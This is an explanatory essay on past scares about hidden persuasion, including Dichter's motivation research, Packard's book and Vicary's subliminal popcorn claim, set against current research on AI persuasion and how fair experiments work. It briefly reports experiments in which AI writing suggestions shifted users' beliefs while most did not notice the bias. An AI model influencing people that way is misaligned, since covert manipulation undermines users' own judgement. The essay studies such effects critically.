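# Real and imagined AI manipulation in the light of earlier scares about hidden persuasion

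## Persuasion, manipulation and how an effect is shown

Hidden persuasion influences what people believe, buy or vote for without their noticing. Since the 1950s the public has heard several times that somebody had found a reliable way to do this, first with psychoanalysis, then with messages flashed on a cinema screen, later with personal data from social media, and most recently with AI chatbots. Some of the people behind these claims invented their evidence, others exaggerated it, and a few had found a real but small effect. Lawmakers and regulators wrote rules in several cases, sometimes well before anyone knew whether the technique worked.

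The stakes are larger with AI, if only because it reaches so many people. Hundreds of millions now encounter AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research for policymakers. Much of the resulting influence is harmless or useful. Identifying the harmful part and judging how strong it is requires a few definitions and a rough idea of how experiments work.

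### Where persuasion turns into manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two kinds. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, so the person can inspect the case and reject it. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. The paper classes threats and force as coercion rather than persuasion, because people can at least in theory resist persuasion.

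Bengio and colleagues report a version of the distinction that puts more weight on awareness. In this version, manipulation means influencing someone in pursuit of a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest argument and leaves people authentically endorsing what they now believe. Most examples fall into the same category under either version. A guilt trip may be an exception, because it plays on a weakness but the target usually knows what is going on.

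Philosophers have argued over such cases for decades without agreeing on a definition of manipulation. Most of the definitions described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) fall into three rough groups. In the first, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal messages, which are too brief or faint to perceive consciously, would be a perfect example if they worked as popular accounts claim, but they probably don't. This definition excludes nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation, since someone under constant nagging is still thinking. Widening it to any non-rational influence includes too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and smart clothes at a job interview. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, with Iago's deception of Othello as the model case, but nagging and peer pressure need not involve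 a trick. Still others define it as pressure that stops short of coercion, which includes nagging but not what Iago does. Several philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, which covers the cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

Even with a settled definition, some cases would mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client about their body. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90% survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, is telling the truth but may still steer the choice.

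This dispute affects how researchers measure manipulation. If they define it as hidden influence, they can ask people what they noticed. Defining it as deception means someone has to check whether the statements were true, since people can be fooled by an argument they noticed from start to finish. A broad definition covers both by treating manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or hiding from them what the influencer is doing, though the exact boundary remains unsettled.

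Calling a message manipulative also doesn't show what effect it had. The message may have failed completely. Sound reasons can also lead to harm, as when someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy.

### Four separate questions

Any claim about a new means of influence contains up to four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

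1. Did anyone actually use the technique?
2. Did it change what people believed or did?
3. Did people fail to notice it?
4. Does the effect hold outside the experiment?

Answering yes to one of these questions gives very little evidence about the others. A cinema owner could splice an invisible message into every film for a year, with nobody noticing, and not sell one extra drink. People may fail to take in a message they cannot see, but the 1957 claim that flashed messages had sold popcorn owed a good deal to the idea that they cannot resist one.

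Open argument, on the other hand, can change people's beliefs a great deal. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, with 2,190 participants, three rounds of conversation with an AI system lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the change lasted at least two months. The published example is a plain exchange of reasons about how steel weakens in a fire. In another experiment, 1,506 people wrote about social media while an AI system suggested text. Their beliefs shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed that the suggestions leaned one way. The effects are similar in size, but only the writing experiment gives much reason to worry that people were unaware of the influence.

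People also commonly use AI for persuasion without a demonstrated effect. Political operatives have tried to spread AI-written material, but AI companies that investigated such operations found little evidence that people shared it widely.

### What a fair test looks like

Suppose a kiosk sells 100 bottles of lemonade in an ordinary week. The next week the owner sets a screen to flash "buy lemonade" too briefly for anyone to see, and the kiosk sells 110. The owner announces that hidden messages raise sales by 10%.

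Many other things could explain the extra ten bottles. The second week may have been hotter, a school trip may have come through, or the staff may have known about the test and pushed lemonade. The increase could also be chance. If customers decide independently, weekly sales of around 100 typically vary by about 10 in either direction (the square root of 100), and the difference between two such weeks typically varies by about 14, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10.

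A randomised experiment deals with these rivals by letting chance decide who receives the influence. Take 100 kiosks and draw lots, so that 50 show the message and 50 show a blank flash in the same week. The kiosks with the blank flash are the control group, which shows what would have happened anyway. Hot weather now raises sales on both sides. If the staff don't know which flash their kiosk has, they can't help the result along. Should the control kiosks sell 5,000 bottles and the others 5,500, luck becomes a poor explanation, because chance would typically move that difference by only about 100. (Real kiosks differ from one another, which widens the margin, so researchers estimate it from the data.)

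The effect size is how large the measured change is. Here it is ten bottles per kiosk per week, or 10%. If 1,000 people walk past each kiosk in a week, the share who buy has risen from 10% to 11%, or one percentage point. These figures all describe the same result, and someone selling the technique will prefer to quote the 10%. Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure how strongly people say they agree with a statement before and after they read a text or talk to a chatbot. Without a control group, this comparison has the same weakness as the kiosk owner's comparison of two weeks.

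Researchers sometimes add a human baseline to the control group, so that they can test whether AI text has more effect than a person's text, as well as whether it has any effect. In an experiment with 8,221 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI-written political propaganda moved opinion by 21.2 points, about as much as real covert propaganda, which moved it by 23.

None of this establishes that the influence went unnoticed. To show that, experimenters need an awareness check. They might ask lemonade buyers whether they saw anything on the screen, or whether anything affected their choice. The two questions can get different answers, because a person may clearly remember an advertisement and sincerely deny that it influenced them. Asking is also a weak test, since people who half-saw something may not mention it. A stricter check is to have buyers guess which of two messages appeared.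 If they are right about half the time, they probably did not perceive the message.

Field evidence comes from ordinary life, such as sales or elections, where nobody is paying people to read. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why effects might be smaller there. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it, being wrong has more serious consequences than in a laboratory, and other people are arguing the opposite. But there is also some reason to expect larger effects, since people seem to find AI systems more persuasive after longer and more personal contact, and most experiments are short. We therefore can't tell from a laboratory result alone whether the effect in ordinary life would be larger or smaller.

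### Moral panics and technology panics

In 1972 the sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the standard account of the kind of public alarm he called a moral panic. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) summarise its usual course in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. The mass media pick up a fairly minor incident and exaggerate it. Politicians and other public figures condemn the people responsible as a threat to society's values. Experts offer warnings and diagnoses, and institutions respond with punishment, surveillance or new laws. The laws often remain after the concern has faded.

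Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, which makes the term awkward to use while the harm is still unknown. A persuasion panic is better defined by timing, as a wave of public alarm about a new means of influence that goes beyond the evidence available at the time. Calling it a panic means that people were sure too early, even if the alarm later proves right. Whether past panics should make anyone calmer about AI is a separate question.

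Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, explains why such episodes recur. The name comes from Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll the same boulder uphill forever. First, the public worries about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians then gain by showing concern, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no shared theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the new one harms everyone who uses it. By the time they ask which users are harmed and by what content, the public has moved on to a newer technology.

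Radio was the subject of a similar scare. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. The heavier consumers were more nervous and slept worse. But the children weren't randomly assigned to crime dramas, so nervous children may have sought them out, or something at home may have caused both the nervousness and the habit. Other scares in *Social media and moral panics* include penny dreadfuls, pinball machines and "video nasties".

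Orben's model is about how slowly science moves, and it doesn't show that the worries were false. Orben also takes seriously the case for not waiting, which the technology scholar David Collingridge made in 1980. He argued that by the time a technology's harms are plain, society has adjusted to it and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

AI fits these models imperfectly. As Luccioni and LaCroix point out, many of the loudest warnings come from the heads and chief scientists of AI companies, whereas Cohen's alarmists were outsiders condemning somebody else. They read this as marketing, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. That may be so in some cases, but a warning can be good marketing and also true. The pattern isn't new in the business of persuasion, since anyone who sells influence gains when the public believes it works.

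### Propaganda fears and the voters of Erie County

The first modern scare of this kind was about wartime propaganda. During the First World War, newspapers on each side printed atrocity stories, some of them false, to make readers see the enemy as monsters. After 1918, several people who had engineered the deception described it in books. According to *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur, 1983), these confessions led to deep concern about what unscrupulous people might do with the mass media. Colleges began teaching "propaganda analysis".

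The concern rested on a picture of modern society as a crowd of isolated individuals, moved by emotion and with few social ties to restrain them. If that were right, a message would reach everybody in much the same form and push them all in the same direction. Later writers called this the magic bullet theory, though probably few scholars held it in so crude a form. The confessions proved that propagandists had used the technique, but not how many readers would have hated the enemy anyway because of the war.

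Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet looked for the effect in the American presidential election of 1940, which they followed in Erie County, Ohio. Interviewers called at every fourth house in May, and from those contacts the researchers picked a representative sample of about 3,000 people. They interviewed a main panel of 600 every month until November, seven times in all. Since repeated questioning might itself change how people vote, they also interviewed three matched groups of 600 once more each, in July, August or October. These groups' answers differed little from the main panel's, so the repeated interviews had probably not distorted the panel's answers.

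People's votes could mostly be predicted from their social and economic status, religion, and town or country residence. The researchers combined these into an index, with rich Protestant farmers at one end and Catholic labourers from the county's main town at the other. Among people at the strongly Republican end, 74% voted Republican, and among those at the strongly Democratic end, 83% voted Democratic. Nearly two-thirds of the people with a great deal of interest in the election had already decided in May, before the parties had nominated anyone. Undecided voters could still be won over, but they were the least interested and paid little attention to campaign material. A later election study by Lazarsfeld's group similarly found that the media mainly reinforced what voters already leaned towards, and that family and friends had more influence.

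These became known as findings of "limited effects". They are good evidence against the magic bullet theory, but weaker evidence about how much effect propaganda has. The control groups in Erie County were used to check the effects of the interviewing, and nobody had kept a random set of voters away from the campaign. Both parties were campaigning at once, so two real effects could have cancelled out. Maxwell McCombs, in the foreword to Lowery and De Fleur's book, adds that several of the findings come from a time before television, when the great majority of voters identified strongly with a party. Lowery and De Fleur also note that uninterested voters who decided late could still decide a close race.

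## Depth psychology in advertising, from the 1930s to the 1960s

Paul Lazarsfeld used both long conversations and statistics to study the milk-drinking habits of the Viennese, before he studied the voters of Erie County. The psychologist Ernest Dichter, one of his students in Vienna, adopted the long conversations but dropped most of the statistics. Lazarsfeld came to doubt that the mass media could do much to change people's minds, but Dichter made a career of advising companies on how to change them.

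The historian Daniel Horowitz writes in *The Birth of a Salesman* that Dichter arrived in New York in September 1938 with $100 and found a job in market research within three days. Dichter set up the Institute for Motivational Research in 1946. Motivation research, a kind of market research that used depth interviews and psychoanalytic ideas to find unconscious reasons for buying, flourished from the late 1940s to the early 1960s. Dichter's main competitors worked in Chicago. James Vicary, a smaller competitor in New York, later became famous for the popcorn claim.

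Customers' answers to companies' questions could be useless, and motivation research promised to solve that problem. The journalist Vance Packard collected examples from the trade in *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), the book that made the field notorious. By his account, a brewery asked its customers whether they drank its light beer or its regular, and they said light by more than three to one, though the company was brewing nine times as much regular. In another example, a researcher asked a group of people whether they had ever borrowed from a personal-loan company, and all of them said no, though the researcher had taken their names from a loan company's records.

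These stories show that people lie to interviewers, or at least flatter themselves, but not that they are unaware of their own motives. Somebody who denies having a loan presumably knows about it. Motivation researchers tended to treat misleading answers and unconscious motives as a single problem, which they offered to solve.

### From the interview to the advertisement

A commission usually began with a meeting where the client described a sales problem and Dichter gave his immediate thoughts. If the client wanted to go on, the institute tested these hunches in interviews with hundreds of consumers and wrote a long report on what the product meant to them. Dichter could then work with the client's advertising agency on a campaign. Horowitz puts the price of a full study in the late 1950s at $20,000 to $60,000. Some clients paid for the study mainly for the conversation with Dichter.

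The depth interview could last several hours and had no fixed questionnaire. The interviewer listened sympathetically and let the person ramble about the product and whatever it brought to mind. In a 1939 study of Ivory soap, Dichter had people talk about bathing. They described baths before special occasions, and he concluded that a bath was a ritual of purification and one of the few times a puritanical American could enjoy touching their own body. The ads that followed used the line "get a fresh start with Ivory Soap". Researchers also interviewed people in groups, because one person's daring remark about laxatives or deodorant encouraged the others to be frank.

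Projective tests were less direct. Researchers showed people something ambiguous and asked them to complete or explain it, on the theory that they would put their own feelings into the answer. Some used the ink blots of the Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach. Others had people make up stories about pictures or fill in a cartoon character's empty speech balloon. Packard describes an advertising agency that showed heavy whisky drinkers portraits of psychiatric patients, asked which one they would like to sit beside on a train, and repeated the test after three drinks. The research director concluded that men drink heavily because they like how drink changes their personality.

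A projective test could also be a decent experiment. Mason Haire, of the University of California, wrote two shopping lists that differed only in whether the coffee was regular or instant. He gave each list to a different group of 50 women and asked them to describe the shopper. Nearly half of those who saw the instant-coffee list called her lazy and a poor planner. In the other group, one woman called the shopper lazy and six called her a poor planner. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the coffee made the difference. This is good evidence that instant coffee had an image problem that women might not have admitted if asked directly. The experiment didn't measure how much the image problem reduced sales, or whether a new advertisement could fix it.

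Most depth research had no such comparison, and its findings depended heavily on who interpreted the interviews. Horowitz finds that Dichter's conclusions often differed from what his data showed. How much they differed is hard to check, because Dichter threw out the original interviews, probably around 1970.

### Plymouths, prunes and tea

Dichter's reputation began with a 1939 study of Plymouth cars for Chrysler, which wanted to know why buyers stuck with older brands. He interviewed a hundred buyers and reported that wives had a large say in the purchase. He also noticed that convertibles made up only 2% of sales but drew middle-aged men into the showroom. In his account, the men associated the convertible with a mistress and then bought a sedan, which they associated with their wives.

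The story spread through the trade press, and *Time* ran an article on Dichter in March 1940. The advertising agency won a $1.5 million contract from Chrysler and gave him a well-paid job. None of this measures how many cars were sold. Most of the details come from Dichter's memoir, which Horowitz considers boastful and vague about dates. Dichter took credit for the first car advertisements in women's magazines, but Horowitz found earlier ones in the *Ladies' Home Journal*.

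In the early 1950s the California prune growers' board came to Dichter because Americans were eating fewer prunes. In word-association tests people answered "old maid", "dried up" and "constipation", and in interviews they remembered stingy landladies and parents who made them eat prunes for their own good. Dichter recommended presenting the prune as a new "wonder fruit". The old advertisements had shown four black prunes in a dark liquid. The new ones showed bright dishes, children playing and, later, pretty figure skaters, and mentioned the laxative effect only near the bottom.

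By 1955, according to Packard, prune consumption and the price paid to growers were both rising while most other crops were doing badly. The industry's spokesmen credited new interest from consumers. They may have been right at least that demand had grown, because a poor harvest could have raised the price but people would then have eaten fewer prunes.

At about the same time, in 1952, the growers had also adopted a state marketing programme, under which every prune grower in California has to pay towards promotion (Alston, Carman and colleagues, 1998, *The California Prune Board's Promotion Program*). Perhaps they sold more prunes because they now had money for publicity, and any cheerful advertisement would have worked. Alston and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of promotion from yearly figures going back to 1949, but they set the results aside because their statistical models failed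 the checks. Either the data were poor or the models were wrong.

The same economists had more success with a test from 1990, in which the industry ran television advertisements for prunes in three cities for 12 weeks and used three other cities as controls. The comparison showed that the advertisements raised demand during the campaign and afterwards. The industry could have run a test like this in 1955.

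Even a good test of the new campaign would not have shown whether Dichter had correctly understood what the public thought of prunes. Another motivation research firm had also studied prunes and gave the opposite advice about mentioning their laxative effect. Its tests suggested that people felt less anxious and liked prunes better when the advertisement raised the subject at the start. Packard reports both opinions but no test comparing the two kinds of advertisement.

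Tea had been in decline for longer, and in 1946 Americans drank a third as much per head as in 1900. Dichter found that advertisements recommending tea to the tired and irritable made people think of illness, and that men thought of it as a drink for club ladies. He also proposed that schoolroom stories of the Boston Tea Party had given Americans a subconscious resistance to tea. The tea trade switched its advertisements from pale blues and yellows to red and showed muscular men drinking iced tea from the pitcher. Packard's most conservative figure for the rise in sales over the next two years is 13%, and he reports rises of up to 25% in test areas. He doesn't say who supplied the numbers or what happened in places that kept the old advertisements. As with the lemonade kiosk, the rise might have had several causes, and it is unlikely that overcoming a resistance dating from the Boston Tea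 Party was one of them.

### What Packard claimed and who supplied it

Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* came out in April 1957 and reached the top of the *New York Times* non-fiction list in August. Mark Crispin Miller writes in his introduction to a 2007 reissue that three million copies were in print by 1975. On the opening page, Packard describes large-scale efforts, "often with impressive success", to channel people's habits, purchases and thoughts, mostly beneath their awareness. He adds in the first chapter that two-thirds of the hundred largest American advertisers had used the approach, and that politicians, fund-raisers and employers were taking it up. He compares the more extreme cases to the world of George Orwell's Big Brother.

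Packard interviewed the industry's researchers, read their trade journals and quoted them at length. They were the right people to ask about what the industry was doing, but they also had the strongest reason to say that their methods worked. The research chief of one agency told him that the way people draw a car just about predicts which petrol they buy, and that agency was selling one of the brands. The success stories about prunes and tea read much as Dichter might have told them to a prospective client.

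Packard knew this was a weakness and devoted a chapter to validity. He reported that some researchers wrote their reports before all the test results were in, and that in 1956 only one project, a study of sentence-completion tests at Columbia University, was trying to validate any of the methods. Companies were spending millions on campaigns based on motivation research but were reluctant to pay to find out whether it was sound.

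Packard took the methods seriously anyway, mainly because businesses did. He argued that people who would cancel a million-dollar television programme over a few ratings points would not use motivation research if they had anything better. This is weak evidence even on his own account, because in the same paragraph he cites a Nielsen company survey that found marketing executives had been right, or mostly right, only 58% of the time.

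Fear of "brainwashing" also made it easier to believe that advertisers could shape people's preferences. During the Korean War Americans had heard a great deal about this supposed Communist method of remaking a prisoner's mind, and 21 captured American soldiers had refused to come home. The encyclopedia entry *Hidden Persuaders* describes a growing Cold War fear that governments would use advertisers' techniques for political ends. Packard encouraged the comparison by likening the way politicians treated voters to Pavlov's conditioning of dogs, and by retelling an engineer's 1956 speech about controlling people through electrodes fitted in infancy.

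The book soon became known for stronger claims than it made. *The New Yorker* summed it up as a report on attempts to turn the American mind into "catatonic dough". But Packard ended the book by telling readers that they could choose not to be persuaded, and that it was hard to manipulate people seriously once they knew what was going on. Salon (1996) still recommended the book as a guide to advertising but objected to its portrayal of women shoppers as easily hypnotised.

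### Politz on method, Bauer on limits

The advertising industry was arguing about depth psychology before Packard wrote. Alfred Politz, whose large research firm used more traditional methods, began publicly attacking it in 1955. He accepted that psychological research could be useful, but said that gullible marketers were buying "pure unadulterated balderdash" as science. He accused some firms of hiring out-of-work actors as interviewers. One of his staff said that nobody could judge from a psychiatrist's couch how a customer would behave in a dime store. Politz had built an experimental shop to watch people buying.

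Politz's more interesting objection to depth interviews was statistical. He thought they could suggest ideas but not test them. A psychiatrist treats one patient, whose troubles are strong enough to cause illness and may be unlike anyone else's. A manufacturer is looking for an influence that millions of people share, which will usually be weak because the choice between two brands of soap matters so little to them. Detecting a weak influence takes large samples and careful measurement.

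Wallace Wulfeck, who chaired the Advertising Research Foundation's committee on motivation research, had similar worries. He said in 1954 that the largest sample he had come across was 200 people, and asked whether that was enough. Packard also describes two leading researchers who studied the same trademark, a little girl used by a bakery group, and gave opposite advice. The client kept the girl, and the researcher whose advice it followed told Packard the story with some pride, but the decision didn't show which of them was right.

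Dichter's institute answered that it might be worth researching the motives of people with "vested interests in alternative research techniques". This was partly fair, because Politz was selling a competing service. Horowitz also connects some of the hostility, such as the jokes about "Herr Doktor Dichter" and "witch doctors", with resistance to Jews and émigrés in a mostly Protestant profession. But Politz's statistical point doesn't depend on his motives, and the institute's reply didn't answer it.

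In a December 1958 talk, Raymond Bauer, a visiting professor at Harvard's business school, asked whether anyone could have the kind of power that Packard's readers feared. The Harvard Crimson reported the talk in *Fear Over Hidden Persuaders Is Exaggerated* (1958). He thought the alarm came from an old hope and horror that somebody would discover how to control people. In his view, psychologists had taken over the role of witches and devils.

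He argued that many of the motives researchers called unconscious and irrational were neither, since buying a car for status is as reasonable as buying one for transport. Using such motives in advertisements also made people aware of them, he said, so consumers might now be harder to reach than ever. An appeal to something truly unconscious would usually provoke strong defences. He thought brainwashing might work when many people put pressure on one, but probably not when one person tried it on many.

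In the *Crimson*'s account, Bauer offered arguments but no measurements. His claim about harder-to-reach consumers needs evidence as much as Packard's claim about easily led ones. His point about brainwashing is the strongest, because interrogators control a prisoner's whole day and can respond to everything the prisoner says, while a television viewer can leave the room. But the argument assumes that the persuader is addressing a crowd and can't respond to each person individually, which was true of every advertiser in 1958.

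### Dichter's defence

Dichter replied to Packard in his own institute's magazine in 1957 and at greater length in *The Strategy of Desire* (1960). In the book, he denied that motivation research was manipulation and argued that progress requires people to understand and change human behaviour. He said persuasion is a normal part of life and begins with an infant's dependence on its mother. He thought Americans felt guilty about comfort because of their puritan past, and that a good advertisement gave them "moral permission" to enjoy what they bought. He was happy to take responsibility for linking convertibles with a longing for freedom.

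Dichter kept to this position for the rest of his career. The encyclopedia entry *Dichter, Ernest* quotes a 1977 interview in which he said that nobody forces anyone to buy a product or believe anything. That is a good answer to a charge of coercion, but Packard's charge was that advertisers played on anxieties people didn't know they had, which they could do without forcing anyone. Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on the definition. A woman who buys soap because the advertisement made bathing sound luxurious may be getting what she wanted. It is harder to say this of women the cosmetics industry made more anxious about their looks, an effect that an advertising executive quoted by Packard described as a triumph.

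### The missing experiment

Companies clearly used motivation research. In late 1954 the trade journal *Printer's Ink* surveyed its panel of marketers, and 32 of the 64 who replied said they had tried it. Most had used fairly tame methods. Twenty-seven had used depth interviews and 12 group interviews, but only one had used ink blots.

A proper test of whether depth psychology sold more prunes would have compared sales in similar towns, randomly assigned to get either the old advertisements or Dichter's on the same budget. A third group of towns would have needed new advertisements by a good copywriter who had never read Freud. Higher sales in Dichter's towns than in those with the old advertisements would show that his campaign worked, but sales would also have to be higher than in the copywriter's towns to show that depth psychology contributed.

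Packard describes nothing like this for prunes or tea. The most careful procedure he reports was Herta Herzog's at the McCann-Erickson agency. She followed 300 to 400 depth interviews with a structured questionnaire for up to 3,000 people, and then tried the finished advertisements on selected consumers. These steps would weed out some bad ideas, but what people think of an advertisement may be a poor guide to what they buy.

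The evidence on awareness is no better. People could see the advertisements but supposedly didn't know why they worked. Researchers usually inferred the unconscious motive from an interview and treated a rise in sales as confirmation. The sales figures came from ordinary shops and there was no experiment, so the question of whether the effect holds outside one hardly arises. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, and it could have been substantial for some products and zero for others.

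Interest in motivation research declined during the 1960s, but parts of it became routine. AM Digital's *Nature and Scope*, a guide to the institute's surviving papers, lists the focus group among the methods the institute used. Companies and political campaigns still gather small groups and let them talk. By 1957 even the critics agreed that such conversations were a good source of ideas, as long as someone tested them afterwards.

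Modest claims about depth psychology would not have made its sellers or its critics famous. John Dollard, a Yale psychologist who advised companies himself, remarked that researchers who promised advertisers "a mild form of omnipotence" got a good reception. Packard also needed the consultants to seem powerful, because a book about unproven methods would have alarmed few people. Betty Friedan, in *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), likewise gave Dichter a leading part in teaching housewives to find fulfilment in shopping, though advertisers had been doing that for decades. Without any conspiracy, critics quote the sellers' claims as admissions, and new customers take the criticism as evidence that the methods work. This happened again with Cambridge Analytica's sales claims in the 2010s.

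Dichter benefited from *The Hidden Persuaders*. According to Horowitz, advertisers telephoned him from all over the country after it appeared, and his institute grew to about 65 employees and around $1 million a year in revenue. Some people assumed that he had paid Packard to write the book.

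## The popcorn experiment of 1957 and the tests that followed

Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* warned about visible advertisements that people supposedly didn't understand. On 12 September 1957, five months after the book came out, James Vicary called a press conference to announce an advertisement that nobody could see.

Vicary said he had tested subliminal advertising for six weeks in a New Jersey cinema. A projector had flashed two messages over the film, "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola", in turn, every five seconds. Each flash lasted 1/3,000 of a second, too short for anyone to notice. He said popcorn sales had gone up by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. He put the audience at 45,699 people. Messaris (2013) reports in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* that the historian Charles Acland thinks this number may have been a "wild estimate".

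The projector was a tachistoscope, a device for showing images very briefly. Cecil Adams notes in *Does subliminal advertising work?* that soldiers had already trained with one in the Second World War to recognise enemy aircraft. Vicary needed it because cinema film runs at 24 frames a second, so a slogan spliced in as a single frame would have stayed on the screen 125 times longer than his flashes. Messaris put the two slogans into a clip as single video frames and found that they were sometimes hard to read but easy to notice. Vicary's method would put 1,440 flashes into a two-hour film, or just under half a second of advertising in total.

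Vicary made fairly modest claims for the flashes, saying they only reminded people and couldn't make anyone act against their wishes. This fits badly with his own figures, since few reminders raise sales by more than half. Vokey points out in *Subliminal Messages* that Vicary also never explained why the method worked three times as well for popcorn as for Coca-Cola.

### What Vicary withheld

Vicary published no sales records or description of his procedure, citing a pending patent. According to Cecil Adams, he wouldn't even name the cinema, which later turned out to be in Fort Lee. A pending patent is a fair reason to keep quiet about how a machine works, but it is hard to see why it would justify withholding popcorn sales figures. A patent also wouldn't have shown that the messages had any effect. Another company, Precon, received one in 1962 for a subliminal technique, and Vokey explains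 that it only had to show that its device could insert the messages.

Joel Saegert, in *Advertising, Subliminal*, lists what a reader would need to know before taking the result seriously. Vicary mentioned no control group that saw the film without the flashes. He also gave no earlier sales for comparison, which would have had to come from the same days and hours, with similar weather, a similar audience and the same stock on the counter. It was also unclear whether people who had never bought anything had started to, regular customers were buying more, or Pepsi drinkers had switched to Coke, effects that would be worth very different amounts to an advertiser.

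Psychologists made similar complaints at the time. Three of them, from the University of Michigan, reviewed the subject in *The American Psychologist* in 1958 and dismissed the cinema test as vague and uncontrolled, according to Scientific American's *Don't Blame Psychologists (Do) for Subliminal Advertising* (1958). One of their points was about the film. Van Rillaer (2003), in *L'imposture de James Vicary sur le conditionnement subliminal*, reports that they criticised Vicary for not comparing several films, because the one he used was *Picnic*, which has plenty of scenes with food in plain view. (Even this detail is a little shaky, since the title of the film only came out after the press conference.)

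An invented example shows how easily a film and hot weather could produce Vicary's numbers. Suppose a cinema shows a war film during six cool weeks in spring. It has 40,000 visitors, of whom 20% buy popcorn and 20% buy a Coca-Cola, so it sells 8,000 of each. For the next six weeks, in summer, the cinema shows *Picnic* with the flashes, and 45,000 people come, partly for the air conditioning. Watching the characters eat makes them hungry, and 28% buy popcorn. The share buying Coca-Cola rises only slightly, to 21%.

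| | Six weeks before | Six weeks with flashes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 40,000 | 45,000 | +12.5% |
| Bags of popcorn | 8,000 | 12,600 | +57.5% |
| Coca-Colas | 8,000 | 9,450 | +18.1% |

The flashes had no effect in this example, yet the table matches the press conference figures to the decimal. Chance was a problem for the lemonade kiosk with its 100 bottles, but it isn't here, because sales of 8,000 would typically vary by only about 90 through luck. A very large audience reduces the effect of luck but not that of the weather or the film, so the figure of 45,699 people sounded more reassuring than it should have.

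Vicary could have run a sound test cheaply by copying the lemonade kiosk test in a single cinema. He could have drawn lots to choose which 21 of the 42 evenings got the slogans, and shown a blank flash on the other 21. In the invented cinema, each set of evenings would draw about 22,500 people, who would buy about 6,300 bags of popcorn. The difference in sales between the two sets would be close to zero, even though sales had risen by 57.5% since the spring.

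### Alarm first, data later

The story spread despite the missing details. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, proposed attaching the invention to the next nuclear bomb due for testing. He asked why a device that could sell popcorn couldn't also sell politicians. In *A virtual social H-bomb*, Fullerton (2010) reviewed reports from the time and found many of the reactions fearful and "wildly overblown". He attributes this mainly to the paranoid intellectual climate of the period.

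The general public may have been calmer than the editors. Elliston's *The Subliminal Scares* describes a May 1958 survey by Ralph Haber, a Yale researcher. About 42% of the people asked had heard of subliminal advertising. Half of those saw nothing unethical in it, and 69% said they would keep watching a television programme even if they knew it contained hidden messages. By then, broadcasters and officials had started to restrict the technique before learning whether it worked.

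In 1958 the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, pressed Vicary for his data and a detailed account of his procedure, but got neither. *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992) says that nobody ever published a primary report of the experiment. One of the most detailed accounts is in *Senior Scholastic*, a magazine for schoolchildren.

### Washington, January 1958

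Vicary gave demonstrations instead. In the best known, in January 1958, several members of Congress and John Doerfer, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, watched a few minutes of a film in a Washington television studio while "Eat Popcorn" flashed every five seconds. Senator Charles Potter of Michigan said, "I think I want a hot dog." As Appel recounts in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, the trade journal *Printer's Ink* joked that the visitors had come to see something invisible, hadn't seen it, and seemed satisfied.

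Vicary used the occasion to play down his invention. He called it "a mild form of advertising" and "a very weak persuader", and suggested that it could also spread public service messages such as "Fight Polio". He had good reason to say this to people who might ban it. But a very weak persuader could not have produced the 57.5% rise in sales he had claimed four months earlier.

The demonstration was almost worthless as a test because the audience knew the message, nobody counted anything, and there was no comparison. People who see nothing on a screen can't tell whether an invisible message is being shown or the projector has broken down, and Pratkanis writes that Vicary's machine did sometimes fail at demonstrations. One member of the commission decided that the method probably didn't work and refused to get excited about it. That was a sensible reaction, but a few minutes in a studio with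 no popcorn on sale couldn't show whether the method worked.

### "Phone now"

The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran a more informative test the same winter, flashing the words "Phone now" 352 times during *Close-Up*, a popular Sunday-evening programme. At Vicary's five-second interval, this would take just over 29 minutes, which fits Cecil Adams's description of a half-hour show. Telephone use did not increase, and nobody called the station.

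This was a better test than the one in Washington, because viewers didn't know the message and the broadcaster could count phone calls. It still had no control group, and the message was odd because it didn't say whom to phone or why. A handful of extra calls would have gone unnoticed among the usual ones. The broadcast is therefore good evidence against an effect near the size Vicary had claimed for popcorn, but weak evidence against a tiny one.

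North American television showed 30 frames a second, so a message inserted as an ordinary frame would have stayed on the screen about a hundred times longer than the cinema's flash of 1/3,000 of a second. If the broadcaster inserted it this way, the Canadian viewers got much more exposure to the message than the audience in Fort Lee, yet they still didn't phone.

After the programme, a presenter told viewers that it had contained a hidden message and asked them to write in with what they had seen or guessed. None of the nearly 500 letters that came had the right answer. Cecil Adams instead describes thousands of letters from people who had felt an urge to fetch a beer, go to the bathroom or change the channel. The smaller number is more likely to be right, because Pratkanis takes it from a February 1958 report in *Advertising Age*.

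### Why the viewers felt hungry

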